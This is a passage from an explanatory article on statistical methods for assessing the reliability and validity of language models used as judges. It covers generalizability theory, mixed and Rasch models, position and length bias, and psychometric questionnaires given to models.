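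So neither percentage is the true one. Messing relies on the linear analysis because it is better suited to predicting how much the share of "safe" verdicts would change with other judging models. Its components depend on how common "safe" verdicts are, so they would not carry over to a set of answers where only half were safe. In Messing's simulations, D-study predictions stayed within 9% of the right value despite various violations, but the simulations did not include rates above 90% or below 10%, so they offer little reassurance about these safety data.

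A logistic model is better for estimating the probability of a particular verdict. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend *generalized linear mixed models*. These combine random effects with a scale suited to the data, such as log-odds. They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and distinguished *benchmark accuracy*, which applies to the exact questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, which applies to all similar questions. In generalizability theory, the questions are fixed for benchmark accuracy and random for generalized accuracy. Two models can differ reliably in benchmark accuracy even if the data do not show which would do better on new questions.

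The mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which the models averaged about 83%, a figure that doesn't show how results on the two sets differed. When a model repeated a question, its results were more consistent on word problems about tables than on logical fallacies, but results on the table problems varied more from question to question.

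Neither component covers the wording of the instruction or the choice of judging model, but an investigator can add both. For yes-or-no verdicts, a suitable model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = μ + c + w + m + cw + cm + wm + cwm

with the same letters as before for case, wording and judging model. HiBayES provides software for fitting Bayesian models of this kind. They do not directly produce a reliability coefficient, so the investigator has to simulate. This means drawing new wordings and models from the estimated distributions, converting the log-odds to probabilities, generating two sets of verdicts, and counting how many differ. The extra step has an advantage, since the share of decisions that would change is easier for an employer to use than a coefficient.

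For ratings with a few levels, Kishore recommends checking the results against an ordinal mixed model, which estimates the distances between neighbouring scores instead of assuming they are equal. The check matters most when many scores bunch at the top or bottom of the scale.

Error can also vary between kinds of case. In Messing's safety data, the run variance ranged from 0.001 for answers about specialised advice to 0.033 for answers about sex crimes. Gui divided the essays into three groups, from most to least predictable vocabulary, and found dependability coefficients of 0.88, 0.87 and 0.84. Relative to the differences between essays, the error was about 40% larger in the least predictable group than in the most predictable. A school that chose its number of systems based on the average error would use too few for the least predictable essays. Gui does not treat unpredictable vocabulary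 as a sign of good or bad writing, so the students affected would not simply be the weaker ones.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Averaging cannot remove a bias that every condition shares, such as the length bias in Kishore's simulation. For example, suppose that the true quality of applications has a variance of 1, and that every acceptable model also rewards a polished style, which is unrelated to quality and adds a variance of 0.5 to the scores. With enough models, wordings and runs, the generalizability coefficient approaches 1, but the correlation between the scores and true quality cannot exceed 1/√1.5, or about 0.82.

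*Reliability without Validity* looked for real models that were both highly consistent and biased. It collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judging models on three benchmarks, all at temperature 0, and tested 16 of the models for both consistency and position bias. It presented each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge without position bias would choose the first answer half the time.

Two of the 16 models were extremely consistent but clearly biased by the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study, but its rate of choosing the first answer was 19 percentage points away from 50%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and 12.5 points. Qwen was also among the three least accurate models on JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer is objectively correct. A model that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent,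 so consistency and bias can occur together, although the researchers call this combination a paradox.

A better design can expose position bias. Suppose a model always chooses the first answer, and each pair appears in only one order. The verdicts then differ from pair to pair and never change between runs, so the analysis counts all the variance as signal and the reliability is 1. If every pair appears in both orders, order becomes a facet of the design. Each answer then wins once, so all pairs have the same average, the signal variance is zero, and the analysis counts the bias as error.

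Length and style are harder to deal with than order because they are part of the case being judged, and reversing the order of two answers leaves them unchanged. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that judging models can also prefer particular styles or keywords, and tend to give higher marks to answers from models of their own family. The institute proposes Bayesian models that assess the judge and the judged system together. Comparing judges can reveal family bias without human marks if judges from several families score the same systems, because each family's judges will favour different systems. But it will not reveal a preference that all the judges share, such as one for long answers.

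Comparison with human labels can reveal such a bias, but the result depends on the statistic used. On MT-Bench, the 21 models in *Reliability without Validity* agreed with human experts on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, which explains only part of it. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume for three possible verdicts, raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78. Most of the rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the researchers left out of the percentages but apparently included in kappa. A model can often identify the better answer when the experts see a clear difference and still do badly at recognising a tie.

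A model's rank also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 models by kappa on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can recognise a correct answer. Agreement with people's preferences is therefore weak evidence of that ability. Human labels may also share the models' biases, since polished writing can impress people too.

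### Models as raters and models as test-takers

A universe score is useful only if there is something stable to average. This requirement is a greater problem for studies that measure a model's own traits than for those that use the model as a rater.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models three questionnaires designed for people, on sexism, racism and moral values. They rephrased the questions, changed the punctuation at the end of the request, and reversed the order of the answer options. Most models handled rephrased questions about as consistently as 150 American participants did, and most gave the same answer at least 75% of the time when the punctuation changed. Reversing the options had a much larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, gave the same answer to only 19% of the questions about sexism.

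The researchers then compared the questionnaire scores with what the models did in practical tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and White users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. Sexism and racism scores correlated negatively with the same biases in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but wrote letters for women that emphasised their warmth. One possible reason is that blunt statements about women trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

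The scores did correlate roughly as they do in people; the correlation between sexism and racism, for example, was 0.47. But with only 17 models, none of the individual correlations is precise, and the 95% interval for this one runs from about zero to 0.78. The weak results for practical behaviour also depend on the choice of tasks, since Jung and colleagues used only one task for each questionnaire. Even so, the study gives good reason not to infer a model's behaviour from a questionnaire. Hung's finding that most differences between models' preference profiles depended on the prompt format supports the same conclusion.

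In the questionnaire study, the model is the object of measurement, so these results do not show that language models rate essays poorly. When a model marks essays, the essays are the object and the model is the instrument. The assumption of stability then holds better in some respects than it does for human markers, because an essay does not change while a model reads it, and a model in a new conversation is unaffected by fatigue or memory of the last essay. The model can still change if its provider updates it.

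Some findings apply to both uses. If the order of answer options changes a model's replies to a questionnaire, it could also change the scores the model gives to essays, and a G-study can include option order as a facet. The sampling problem described earlier is more severe for researchers who study traits. Some statistical checks on questionnaires require a sample of individuals, and Jung and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether one language model corresponds to an individual or to a population. Other researchers have created "individuals" by giving one model many invented personalities, but the results may depend on which personalities they choose.

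### Which method suits which question

Generalizability theory has several alternatives, and most of them are better at something else.

*Many-facet Rasch measurement* estimates how harsh each judging model and each wording is, and adjusts the scores accordingly. For a yes-or-no verdict, the basic model is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = quality of the case − severity of the wording − severity of the model

This is useful when different models have scored different cases, as long as the sets overlap enough to compare the models. An applicant who happened to get the strict model would receive a fairer score. John Stahl, a supporter of the method, argues that it aims to reproduce the underlying quality "rather than forcing judges to generate the same raw score". His argument is only partly fair as a criticism of generalizability theory, because the generalizability coefficient already ignores differences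 in severity when all cases are scored under the same conditions.

The basic Rasch model has no interactions, so it assumes that all judging models would rank the cases in the same order, apart from chance. Messing's three safety judges hardly differed in severity but often disagreed about particular answers, so adjusting for severity would have achieved little. Researchers can add interactions to the Rasch model or look for judges that fit it badly. According to Kishore, highly consistent language models are also a problem, because the method assumes some randomness in a rater's scores and can flag a judge for having too little.

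*Item response theory* is more useful for studying the questions in a test or the criteria in a checklist. A common version is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

where θ is the ability of the person or AI system, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong from weak performers. The method estimates the precision of a score at each level of ability, which helps when error is uneven along the scale. A benchmark developer can use it to drop questions that every system gets right. The usual version assumes that a single ability explains all the answers, and it needs many test-takers or AI systems to estimate *a* and *b* well.

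Mixed models overlap with generalizability theory, since most G-studies of language models now use them to estimate the variance components. Generalizability theory adds the D-study, and a mixed model can also estimate how much features of the case, such as its length, affect the verdict.

None of these methods can show on its own that a verdict is right. For that, researchers need cases with known answers, such as L. Y. Zhu's science answers, and many decisions have none. No one knows the correct score for a job application, for example, and records of who did well in the job cover only the people who got it. An employer can still test for specific mistakes without knowing the correct scores, by changing one irrelevant feature. If adding three sentences with no new information raises the applications' scores, the model is rewarding length.

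| Method | Question it answers best | Main weakness for judging models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability theory | How many wordings, models and runs does a score need? | Counts shared bias as signal |
| Many-facet Rasch measurement | Which models or wordings are unusually harsh, and how should scores be adjusted? | Leaves out disagreement about particular cases unless researchers add it |
| Item response theory | Which questions or criteria separate strong from weak cases, and how precise is each score? | Usually assumes a single underlying quality |
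| Logistic or ordinal mixed models | What affects a yes-or-no verdict or a short rating scale? | Reliability takes an additional calculation |
| Known answers and controlled edits | Is the verdict right, or does an irrelevant feature change it? | Known answers are scarce, and each edit tests only one feature |

Kishore thinks most research should include at least a G-study and D-study, a comparison with trained human raters, and tests for the irrelevant features most likely to matter. Many-facet Rasch measurement is worth adding when researchers need to identify and adjust for particular models or wordings. An employer who can run only one check should probably use human-scored applications and controlled edits, because these can reveal a mistake that all the models share.
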